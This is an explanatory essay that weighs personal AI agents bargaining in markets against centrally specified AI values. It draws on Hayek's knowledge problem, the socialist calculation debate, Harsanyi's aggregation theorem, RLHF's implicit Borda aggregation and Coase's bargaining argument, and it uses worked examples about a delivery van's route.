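# Personal AI agents trading in markets as an alternative to centrally specified AI values

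## The knowledge problem and the two designs

An AI system that acts for many people needs an account of what they want and a way to decide whose wishes prevail when they conflict. In one approach, central value specification, a developer or public body fixes the values or welfare measure that the system pursues for everyone. Another approach gives each person or organization (the principal) a delegate, an AI agent that searches, bargains or trades on the principal's behalf. The agreements among delegates then determine what happens. The idea of delegates draws on economics, especially Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning.

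For example, a carrier might want to send a van down a street of ten households at five every morning. Avoiding the street would cost the carrier $12 a day. Nine households sleep at the back and would hardly notice the noise, so each would accept it for 50 cents. The tenth has a newborn, and the parents would want $15.

A central system would estimate what the noise costs each household and what the detour costs the carrier, combine the estimates into a measure of aggregate welfare (a single score for how well off all the affected people are), and choose the route with the higher score. How to weigh one person's loss against another's is a hard question, but suppose the system simply adds up dollars. With complete information, it would put the cost of the noise at $19.50 and send the van on the detour.

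With delegates, each household's agent names the least its principal would accept. The carrier's agent finds that passage costs $19.50 and also picks the detour. Months later the baby sleeps through the night, the parents' minimum drops to $1, and the total price of using the street falls to $5.50. The carrier's agent now pays, and the two sides have $6.50 in savings to divide.

With full knowledge and honest agents, the two designs reach the same decision. They differ when the central system has no information about the newborn. If it relies on a survey in which the typical household loses a dollar's worth of comfort, it estimates the harm at $10 and sends the van through.

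The case is a variant of one in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay that Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity. Krier imagines a household whose delegate knows that a child has asthma and quotes delivery trucks a high price for entering the street. A truck's delegate then works out whether paying is cheaper than taking another route. He calls a delegate "a fiduciary extension of yourself", meaning that it owes its principal the loyalty a trustee owes a client. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of such agents, defines them as systems that act "on behalf of human principals", and Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, hopes they will be people's "faithful representatives". "Coasean" refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict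 by private agreement if bargaining took little time, effort or money. Who pays depends on who holds the right at the start. The ten households collect money only if they have a right to quiet. If the carrier has a right to make noise, they have to pay it to stay away. Krier treats that initial allocation as a constitutional choice for democratic politics, which delegates cannot make.

The central design also has a standard statement, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives and criticizes: AI systems with several principals should "maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences".

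### Hayek's argument

The knowledge problem, as Hayek (1945) described it in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, is that the facts needed to plan an economy exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the heads of separate people. Hayek granted that if one mind had all the relevant information about people's preferences and the available means, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic. Economists had already worked out that the rate at which one good can replace another must be the same in all their uses. Otherwise, moving some of each good would make somebody better off without making anyone worse off.

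Hayek had in mind everyday facts that particular people know, such as that a machine is standing idle or that there is surplus stock to use when a delivery fails. A shipper, for example, makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek allowed that a panel of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but it lacks this local knowledge. Statistics would not help the panel much either, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the difference may be what matters for the decision. "Ten households, average harm one dollar" is a statistic of this sort. Circumstances also keep changing, and Hayek thought central planning would be far less difficult if a plan could stand for years.

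Hayek concluded that decisions must rest with the "man on the spot". But that person sees only his own surroundings and has to fit his plans to those of millions of strangers, which Hayek thought prices let him do. Suppose that somewhere in the world a new use for tin has appeared, or a source of tin has dried up. A firm that makes cans has to know for itself how much tin a can takes, whether another material would serve, and how many customers would leave if cans cost more. From the market it learns only that tin now costs more relative to the other things it buys, which means that somebody else has a more valuable use for some of the tin it used to buy. In either case the firm economizes on tin, without ever learning who wanted it, whether a mine closed, or which other firms also cut back.

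Only a few people need to know why tin has become scarcer. They redirect supplies, others fill the gaps this leaves, and the effect spreads to tin's substitutes, the substitutes for those, and everything made from any of them. A price signal is the information about scarcity and demand that a price passes on in this way to people who do not know the causes.

Hayek wrote that users of tin "move in the right direction", not that the result is perfect, and he thought prices work less well the more rigid they are. He also conceded that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have arrived at the same solution. His case against the planner therefore depends on what a central authority can find out, and anything that changes this bears directly on his case. The case also depends on institutions. Gogoll's (2026) reconstruction of the argument in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* includes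 the condition that prices coordinate people only where there is competition and a system of property rights, and a population of delegates does not automatically have either.

### Knowledge that nobody can hand over

The parents of the newborn could easily tell a planner about the baby. Such knowledge is dispersed but easy to state, though asking everybody for it all the time would be slow and expensive. Much of what people know is harder to pass on because it is tacit, meaning that they can act on it but cannot fully put it into words. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, an essay by the economist Lynne Kiesling on her blog Knowledge Problem, borrows the economist Don Lavoie's example that most people can ride a bicycle, but hardly any could write down the physics that keeps it upright. Buyers and sellers rely on this kind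 of know-how when they judge that a deal seems suspicious.

Some knowledge also does not exist until a person has to choose. Kiesling asks what her reader would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water. The reader has no good answer without a context, but has one at an airport, where the can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or at a café after a five-mile walk in 80-degree heat, where the can costs $1.49. A survey the evening before would have collected guesses. Kiesling notes that Hayek only began to point toward this idea in 1945 and developed it in the 1960s.

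Better machines would help more with some kinds of knowledge than with others. Easy communication helps a lot with facts that people can state. Tacit knowledge leaves traces in behaviour that a machine can observe, although it may not survive when a delegate does the choosing. When a preference forms only in the act of choosing, there is nothing to collect beforehand. Kiesling infers that no amount of computation can replace people making their own choices in markets, because predicting from past data is different from acting on private knowledge as it arises. That inference seems too strong, because a system could predict the airport purchase fairly well without any access to the traveller's mind, and how well would have to be measured. Her argument about the limits of prices is stronger, because prices reflect only decisions to buy or sell, and much of what people care about never leads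 to either.

### The calculation debate

Hayek was joining a 25-year-old argument. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, had claimed that a socialist economy could not calculate. If the state owns all the mines, machines and steel, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Mises pictured officials deciding whether to build a railway. The line would save labour and coal in transport but use up labour, iron and machinery in construction. Without a common unit, the officials could not tell whether it would save more than it used up. Even if they knew exactly which goods people needed most urgently, Mises argued, they could not value the means of producing them.

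This differs from Hayek's objection, and it matters for AI because it implies that learning what everyone wants, however thoroughly, is only part of the job. Mises also acknowledged that monetary accounts leave things out. If a new waterworks spoils a beautiful waterfall, its accounts will include that loss only through reduced tourist traffic. He thought people could weigh such things directly, without a price.

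The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 and 1937 that a socialist state could have prices without private owners. Households would buy consumer goods freely. Managers of state firms would be told to keep costs down and to produce up to the point where the cost of one more unit equalled its price. A central planning board would set the prices of inputs, raising them when demand exceeded supply and lowering them when supply exceeded demand, until the two matched. The board would not need to know why an input such as tin was short. Lange credited Mises with having made socialists face the problem.

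Hayek replied in *Socialist Calculation* (1940) that economists had given up on planning in physical units such as energy and on having planners compute all values themselves. Only Lange's imitation of competition was still in dispute. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek objected to it by asking what would motivate the managers and who would check their figures, and he predicted an army of controllers.

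By 1967 Lange had a new reply to Hayek. He wrote that if he were to redo his essay, he would answer "so what's the trouble?", put the equations on an electronic computer, and have the solution in less than a second. In his view, the market was itself a kind of computer, but a slow one that was prone to oscillate. He admitted that some economic problems were too complex for any machine, and that forecasts of consumer demand still needed confirmation from actual markets.

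Computers can solve the many equations that central planning requires, but they do not supply the numbers that go into them, and Hayek's objection was about those numbers. Lange's older scheme is better at obtaining them because it draws on what households buy and managers order, much as a market does. A central AI system could do the same by posting prices and watching how people respond.

History has not fully settled the debate. Boettke, Candela and Truitt's *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, a history sympathetic to Mises, recounts how the socialist economist Robert Heilbroner announced in 1990 that Mises had been right, and how that consensus then faded. Duncan Foley, for example, argued in 2020 that computers could in practice handle problems of the size Mises thought hopeless. The Soviet collapse is evidence against planning by command, but it is weaker evidence against Lange's proposal,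 because Soviet officials allocated goods by order and never used his trial-and-error prices.

### From planning to AI values

Krier applies the argument to AI, calling the idea of advanced AI as a single all-knowing mind "the central planner's fallacy all over again". On this argument, a system that maximizes everyone's welfare must know how each option would affect each person, as that person sees it. That knowledge is dispersed, partly tacit and partly not yet formed, so the system will fall back on averages and last year's data, as planners did. There is some evidence that present methods do this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes a widely recognized problem in which developers fine-tune language models on human preferences as if those preferences were homogeneous and static.

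But applying Hayek's argument about economic planning to AI values is an analogy, and only evidence can show how far it holds. Hayek's examples were tin and steamers, and he wrote when a central authority learned about the population mostly through statistical reports. An AI system that talks with millions of people every day has a very different way of learning about them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model what happens when local knowledge can be passed to a central decision-maker. A headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafés, have to decide who owns the premises. As long as a manager cannot pass on her knowledge of the neighbourhood, total output is higher if she is the owner, because ownership strengthens her incentive to keep learning. Once AI can record and transmit that knowledge, central ownership is sure to yield more whenever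 λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which directing the cafés jointly multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of the ordinary return that she could secure without headquarters. If she could secure a fifth of it, joint direction has to raise the return by more than 60 percent. The model shows that Hayek's conclusion depends on a premise about which knowledge can be passed on, and that AI may be making that premise false. It does not show that one system should hold everyone's values, because it concerns firms and its headquarters maximizes output. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list human preferences, especially unusual ones, among the things machines "may always struggle to learn perfectly", though they expect such exceptions to shrink.

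People who build these systems report that the transfer takes effort and is incomplete. In *Context Engineering*, cpwalker describes a start-up that spent three years accepting risky contract terms to win customers. A model given the full record would mistake those terms for the company's standards, because only a lawyer who was there knows they were compromises. This is one practitioner's example, but personal choices raise the same difficulty, since a family's purchases during a year of unemployment are a poor guide to what it values.

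The analogy can also fail because many of the things people want AI to respect, unlike tin, have no price. Gogoll argues that ethically relevant knowledge inside software companies is as dispersed as the knowledge Hayek described, but that nothing like the price system gathers it. In his example, a developer knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but sees this only as a technical trade-off. No price change would signal the delay to anyone else, and a user's delegate would not bargain over it unless somebody had told the delegate about it.

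Hayek's buyer of tin already knew his own trade, but a personal agent has to learn what its household wants before it can quote a price. A central system serving ten households has the same problem on a larger scale. The agents therefore have a knowledge advantage only if each comes to know its own household better than one system would know all ten, and in principle the one system could talk to each household just as its agent would.

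## How one system would optimize everyone's welfare

Even if the central system talks to all ten households and learns how each ranks a quiet morning against everything else it cares about, it still cannot choose a route for the van. It has to put the ten rankings on a common scale, combine them into one score for each action, and look for the action that scores highest. The common scale was easy to find in the van example only because the system counted in dollars. A dollar matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, so welfare measures usually count utility instead, which is a number for how good an outcome is for a person.

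### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a fixed group of people and lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, the ranking is complete and consistent, and anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B. Such a person ranks lotteries as if by giving each outcome a number and taking the average.
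- The overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are for the group, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

The overall ranking therefore has the form W = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where uᵢ is the utility of person i and wᵢ is a positive weight.

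By the Pareto principle, two options that leave everybody equally well off must get the same overall score, so the score can depend only on people's utilities. If a fair coin decides between two options, each person's utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the two options, and by the axioms the overall score must be halfway too. Other probabilities give weighted averages in the same way. A score that preserves these averages must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect how the options rank.

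Anyone who objects to the sum has to reject one of the premises, even though none of them involves adding. People who value equality for its own sake have a reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. Suppose Ana and Ben can either toss a coin, with 10 for the winner and 0 for the loser, or take a certain 4.9 each. Both prefer the toss because it is worth 5 to each of them on average, but it is sure to leave one of them with nothing.

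Another limit is that the theorem does not extend from known probabilities to ordinary uncertainty (Mongin and Pivato 2018). Two litigants may both prefer a trial to a settlement because each expects to win. They agree on what to do only because they disagree about the facts, so their agreement is a poor reason for a central system to choose a trial. Most decisions an AI system would make for a population involve this kind of uncertainty.

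### Weights and units

Even where the premises hold, they don't set how much weight each person's utility gets. A person's choices leave the unit and zero point of her utility scale arbitrary, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Suppose policy X gives Ana 10 and Ben 0, and policy Y gives each of them 4. With equal weights, X wins by 10 to 8. Halving Ana's scale makes X worth 5 to her and Y worth 2, but she would still make all the same choices. For example, she would still be indifferent between Y and a 40 percent chance of X with nothing otherwise. But Y now wins by 6 to 5. Keeping her original scale and giving her a weight of one half has the same effect, and the two policies tie when her weight is two thirds of Ben's. The decision therefore depends on how Ana's scale is weighted against Ben's, and even a complete record of her own choices would not contain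 that number.

Other ways of combining utilities need different information. Judging outcomes only by the worst-off person's utility favours Y, but the designer has to know who is worse off. Multiplying the utilities also favours Y, by 16 to 0, and halving Ana's scale would not change the ranking because it halves both products. However, the products depend on where each person's zero point lies, so the designer has to justify the zero points instead of the scales.

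Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepted that nobody can add utilities in different units, but he thought people compare one another's utilities all the time. For example, someone with a spare concert ticket gives it to the friend they think would enjoy the concert most. Harsanyi treated such a judgment as an estimate of how a person's upbringing, character and circumstances determine what they get out of a situation. He expected occasional significant errors, especially about people from very different cultural and social backgrounds. He also thought some comparisons might be impossible, such as judging how much others really enjoy esoteric abstract art that the judge doesn't enjoy, but he believed that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases.

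An AI system with detailed knowledge of millions of people could probably make these estimates better than a friend with a ticket, but it would still need a definition of what it was estimating. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices among gambles and may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was making the word precise rather than confusing two quantities. Her reply seems reasonable, but it concerns the scale for a single person, so a system couldn't use it to work out how many of Ben's units equal one of Ana's.

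### What preference training adds up

AI companies already combine many people's preferences into one score. All the leading labs use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives higher scores to the answers raters tend to choose, and trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The usual fitting method assumes that raters pick answer a over answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the score. This formula describes one person who is sometimes inconsistent, so the method treats disagreement among raters as noise even when they disagree because they want different things.

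Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fitted scores then represent. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. This ranking can differ greatly from one based on the sum of utilities. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families that have no use for information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20 percent gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants adds an average of 3.2 units per user, but in four out of five comparisons users prefer the answer without them, so the chatbot learns to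 leave them out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues see this as only partly a defect, because a system that followed the strongest preferences could serve a few extremists. But the developer has still chosen, unintentionally, how to weigh different people's preferences.

Later research found more ways in which the result can depart from what raters want. One is that adding a near-copy of an answer can change which answer has the highest Borda count. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the developer adds C, a paraphrase of B that everybody likes slightly less than B. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with either rival, so its count is 0.6. B wins 40 percent against A and all of them against C, so its count is 0.7. B now comes first, even though most raters still prefer A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that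 language models readily generate such near-copies, and describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The correction depends on a measure of how similar two answers are, which the designer has to choose.

Halpern and colleagues also describe how a reward model can score one answer higher even when every rater prefers the other, a failure that voting rules normally avoid. This can happen because, in practice, the model cannot score every answer independently and has to generalize from answers that raters saw to answers they did not.

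If the aim is to maximize users' average utility, the main obstacle is that a comparison between two answers records which one a person prefers but not how strongly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that the method delivers, for the least favourable population. The distortion depends on β, which measures how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. When β is high, people with slight and strong preferences make the same choice almost every time, so the data contain little information about strength. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). For β = 5 this bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee users more than about 40 percent of the achievable average.

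Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF could do far worse than this limit, with a loss that grows exponentially in β. Nash learning, which trains a model to do at least as well as any rival model in head-to-head comparisons, came as close to the limit as any method can. But Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the model tends to give. Without the mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps the rewards also does about as well as any method can. So disagreement among users does not by itself make RLHF a bad way to raise average usefulness.

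One comparison from each rater is not enough to protect minorities, because each answer wins half the time both when people do not care and when they are split evenly between two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater would, under mild conditions, provide enough information to pursue any welfare measure. Developers can also keep a record of disagreement by training a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to elicit one. A model that estimated a range, and judged answers by its low end, did so for 13 percent and recognized helpful answers about as well.

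Even when the questions are better, raters can gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, for instance by ranking the strongest rival of their favourite lower than they really would. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the wishes of one person chosen by lot. This is a serious drawback if the system is meant to serve everyone.

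### Values in writing

AI companies also write down the values they want their models to follow. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to train its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave and whose instructions they should follow when the company, a developer and a user disagree. Both companies let developers and users change some of a model's default behaviour, within limits the company sets.

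These documents are central value specifications because one company writes them for everybody, but they don't maximize a sum or contain anything like Harsanyi's weights. For example, a principle that a model should consider people outside the conversation doesn't specify how much their interests count against the user's. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views about principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when principles conflict. Written values are still easier to criticize than a reward model, where the weighing is hidden in the fitted scores.

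### What a central system can do better

A central system has advantages over separate bargains. It can more easily account for externalities, which are effects that an action's price leaves out. If the van's exhaust harms people in the next street, delegates would have to find those households and bring them into the deal, while a central system only has to include their losses in its score.

A central system can also correct for wealth. Poor parents might accept $3 for a broken night because they need the money, but the system could count their sleep as much as anyone else's. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how much weight each person's welfare gets, so a designer can choose the weights on moral grounds.

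The remaining advantage concerns decisions that depend on one another. Suppose households need 100 units of electricity, each unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel to make, and each unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity. Producing 100 units of electricity would be too little, because the steel mill needs some of it. A planner who knows these requirements can solve for both amounts at once and order about 105 units of electricity and 10.5 of steel. Separate firms have to work toward those amounts through rounds of orders and price changes, and may run short on the way. The same calculation works for thousands of industries. If A is the table of what each industry needs from the others per unit of output, and d is what consumers want, total output is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, a formula from the economist Wassily Leontief.

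### Does AI overturn Hayek?

All of this assumes that the central system has the numbers, which Hayek thought no central authority could get. In a June 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu asked whether AI had changed that. He considered "AI socialism", the idea that AI lets planners work out the best allocation, and called it a superficial critique of Hayek. This was partly because Hayek cared about how an economy adapts to change and creates new information, as well as how it processes existing information.

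His other reason was about power. Some five million Ukrainians died of famine in the early 1930s, and Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and deliberately used it to extract as much grain as possible. This objection would hold even if AI completely solved the knowledge problem. It also applies to AI values, because whoever sets the weights in a welfare measure decides how much each person's losses count.

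Acemoglu thought AI raised a deeper problem for Hayek's followers, because markets might stop being decentralized if most people get their information from a few companies' models. He concluded that keeping knowledge dispersed might require regulation, which Hayek's admirers usually oppose. Personal agents could raise the same problem, since they might all run on a few companies' models.

The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies more fully to the planners, arguing that even a superintelligence needs prices. One of its arguments is about tacit knowledge. A bank manager senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, but she could not list the cues. The essay concedes that people once said the same about driving, and that cars now drive themselves. But it argues that the manager interprets the situation through years of experience,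 and that any data set about her meetings reflects somebody's decision about what to record. This reply has the same weakness as Kiesling's argument about the airport purchase, since a bank can test how well a system predicts defaults.

The essay is more persuasive about knowledge that does not yet exist. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. People came to want it partly because it existed. No central system could have found that preference beforehand, however many people it questioned. But Morita did not get the idea from a price either. He learned from sales that he was right, and a central system could also learn by launching products and seeing how people respond. It would need to run many independent experiments, including some that it expected to fail, and people would have to be free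 to refuse the products.

The essay's claim that "a reward function can't evaluate its own weights" is closest to the problem with Ana and Ben. However intelligent a system is, it can't derive the weights from the data, because the data don't contain them. Markets don't derive them either. They measure everything in money, which in effect gives more weight to people who have more of it. Prices therefore provide an answer to Harsanyi's open question, though that answer may not be just.

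Whether the central design can work without prices depends on how much of the economy it is meant to replace. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI helps with processing information but leaves the knowledge problem of Mises and Hayek unsolved. He adds that planning inside a company works only because the company can look up prices in outside markets. If he is right, a system that ran the whole economy would destroy the prices it relied on. A system that set the values of AI assistants while leaving markets in place would be more like the company. It could look up what the detour costs the carrier and would have to estimate only things without prices, such as sleep.

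### A simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with markets by computer simulation. Each economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives a noisy estimate of demand, off by about 3 percent on average, and uses Leontief's formula to set output for every sector. It then raises output of essential goods toward 94 percent of demand where capacity allows. In the market, each firm belongs to one sector and adjusts its output to expected profit over ten rounds. Prices rise in sectors with shortages and fall in sectors with surpluses. A "meta-market" adds smoother prices and a larger emergency supply.

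A separate part of the program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption, rights violations and environmental damage. It adds up the losses using 25 sets of random weights, and lower scores are better.

| System | Mean loss, ten training worlds | Mean loss, five holdout worlds | Essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.102 | 0.110 | 8% |
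| Market | 0.307 | 0.313 | 78% |
| Meta-market | 0.268 | 0.270 | 67% |

The planner beat the meta-market in all fifteen worlds under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero also used a search program to look for combinations of cyberattacks, corruption, bad data and other shocks that would make the planner lose. It found none, though it ran for only eighteen steps in each of five kinds of world. The closest case was an economy short of capacity, where the planner's loss was 0.237 and the meta-market's was 0.318. The ranking was the same in another hundred simulated worlds.

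Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as evidence for planning, and his reasons are convincing. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, so in a typical world 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm and none can enter, while the planner supplies every sector. The program also gives the planner the table of input requirements, the capacities and the local information that Hayek considered hard to collect. It fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, and it doesn't require the market's firms to buy inputs from one another. Only the planner has a rule that puts essential goods first. This probably explains much of the gap in the fuel crisis, since a market with strategic reserves or emergency procurement might have done much better.

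Neither market contains anything like a personal delegate. Households appear only as a formula that lowers demand when prices rise, so nobody bargains or can be compensated for a loss. The simulation shows that a planner with good data and a rule for emergencies outperforms a market with missing firms, but it does not test whether a planner could get that data.

The scoring has the same difficulty as the choice between Ana and Ben. Fernández Salguero notes that the eleven losses have arbitrary scales and that drawing the weights at random does not fix this. A loss that ranges from 0 to 1 will tend to outweigh one that varies only slightly, whatever the average weights. A weighted sum also allows enough extra output to make up for violated rights. He suggests ruling out any outcome that breaches basic rights before comparing the rest on welfare.

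## What the proponents of personal delegates propose

Proponents of personal delegates want the carrier and the ten households to settle the van's route among themselves. Their main economic argument comes from Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Coase argued that stopping a factory's smoke protects its neighbours but harms the factory, and that the problem in such cases is to avoid the more serious harm. Most economists at the time thought the factory should pay damages, pay a tax or move away.

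### Coase's argument

In Coase's main example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a neighbouring farm and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three steers destroy 6, so the third steer adds $3 of damage a year.

If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping the third. In both cases he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. The entitlement, the legal right a party holds before bargaining starts, therefore determines who pays but doesn't affect the size of the herd.

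Bargaining can also do better than a rule that makes people pay for damage. Suppose a field yields a crop worth $12 that costs $10 to grow, and the cattle destroy $3 worth of it. With full compensation the farmer still makes $2, so he keeps planting and the cattle-raiser keeps paying $3. Both would be 50 cents better off if the cattle-raiser paid him $2.50 to leave the field empty. A planner would need to know both men's accounts to find this solution.

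The economist George Stigler restated the argument as what he called the Coase theorem. If entitlements are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the arrangement that produces the most value, whoever holds the entitlements. If another arrangement were worth more in total, they could switch to it and divide the difference so that everyone gains.

"Value" here means what people would pay or accept, which depends partly on how much money they have. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a right to pollute at a low price because he needs cash. He also notes that people often demand much more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Who holds the right at the start can therefore change the outcome, even when bargaining is free.

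Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find someone to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. They will only make a deal if they gain more from it than these transaction costs.

Suppose that negotiating over the van's route costs the equivalent of $10 a day. While the newborn is still waking up, the detour is worth $7.50 a day more than the street. Once the baby sleeps through, the street is worth $6.50 a day more than the detour. Neither gain would cover the cost of negotiating, so the route depends on who has the legal right. Under a right to make noise, the van takes the street, which wastes $7.50 a day until the baby sleeps through. Under a right to quiet, it takes the detour, which wastes $6.50 a day after that. If delegates cut the cost of negotiating to $1 a day, the parties could agree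 on the better route in both periods under either right, provided that the parents would pay as much for quiet as they would demand for giving it up.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase called the theorem a "stepping stone" toward the study of economies in which bargaining is costly. In such economies, other arrangements may work better than bargaining. One firm can own both the farm and the cattle and decide without negotiating, the government can regulate, or everyone can put up with the harm. Coase thought that economists overrated regulation, but that it was most likely to help when a nuisance such as smoke affects many people.

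His argument therefore supports whichever arrangement achieves the result at the lowest cost. AI could make both private bargaining and regulation cheaper, so falling costs alone don't show that delegates would beat a central system.

### Trading agents before language models

Long before language models existed, computer scientists proposed letting software trade. *Markets and Computation*, which Mark Miller and Eric Drexler published in 1988, described "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs would pay for processor time and storage, charge one another for services, and pass their costs on to their users.

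Miller and Drexler applied Hayek's argument to computers. Thousands of programmers know which tasks are urgent and how best to run them, and an operating system with fixed rules can't use all that knowledge. They also drew on Coase's work on firms to argue that, for very small tasks, the bookkeeping would cost more than flexible prices could save, so small programs would group together and stop charging one another. The result would be "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". These programs were meant to use computers efficiently, and they represented people only in the sense that users chose what to pay for.

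In the 1990s, researchers at the MIT Media Lab built Kasbah, a website whose purpose was to represent people through software agents. Chavez and Maes write in *Kasbah* that they originally wanted to reinvent classified ads. A user created an agent to buy or sell something, set parameters that guided and limited it, and left it to deal with other people's agents. About two hundred people tried a revised version in an experiment in October 1996. *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith 1998) describes a later marketplace where such agents negotiated and closed deals for their owners.

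Kasbah's users had to set parameters to express what they wanted, whereas an agent built on a language model can take in anything a person tells it, such as the fact that their baby has started sleeping through the night.

### Krier's street

Krier's proposal depends on this ability. In his example of the child with asthma, the household's delegate learns what the family wants from conversations and adjustable settings, and it keeps learning over time. Krier expects its picture of the family to become detailed but never perfect.

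The family's agent quotes trucks a price based on how much the parents want to avoid diesel fumes. Trucks that enter the street pay this "clean air fee" to the household and its neighbours, and other trucks take a different route. Krier would automate most enforcement through reputation systems and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. He still wants courts for companies that refuse to pay.

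Prices would vary with the situation. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach the hospital, the other delegates could drop their prices to zero, or even pay drivers to clear the way. Krier contrasts this with his former neighbourhood in London, which essentially banned through traffic at certain times, to the annoyance of taxi drivers and local merchants. Under his scheme, a taxi driver could pay to drive through.

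He doesn't want money to settle everything, so he proposes that delegates use payments for commercial matters such as delivery routes. On community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, each person would have an equal vote regardless of wealth.

Payments and votes can give opposite results. Once the baby sleeps through, payments would let the van use the street, because the carrier saves more than the households lose. A simple vote on whether to admit the van would keep it out, since all ten households lose something and each vote counts the same however small the loss. Payments take the size of the loss into account, but they also give richer people more influence.

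Somebody therefore has to decide which mode applies, and Krier's examples show how hard this can be. He lists neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes. But in his example of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, the developer's agent looks for a price that every homeowner would accept. To stop one owner from holding out for a very high price, Krier suggests bargaining clubs that make a single joint offer.

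### Other versions of the idea

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Peyman Shahidi and four co-authors, is mostly about ordinary markets such as housing and jobs. It predicts that delegates will be adopted first where people already hire human agents or rely on large platforms to find a match. A delegate could compare thousands of options and conduct many negotiations at once. Because its time costs little, it could also start early, such as by bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

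Shahidi and his co-authors also expect delegates to make it practical to use better market rules. One known method matches workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. It requires everyone to rank many options, which few people have the patience to do. A delegate could produce the ranking from a description of what its principal wants.

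They also expect new frictions. One is congestion. When sending a tailored job application takes almost no effort because of AI, employers receive so many that picking the right person becomes harder. Another is price obfuscation, in which sellers make prices more confusing to defeat delegates that compare them. Price differences between sellers largely survived easy internet search, which many economists had predicted would eliminate them. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices. If a delegate finds the one flat its principal loves, other flats become poorer substitutes and the landlord can charge more. The chapter leaves the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question.

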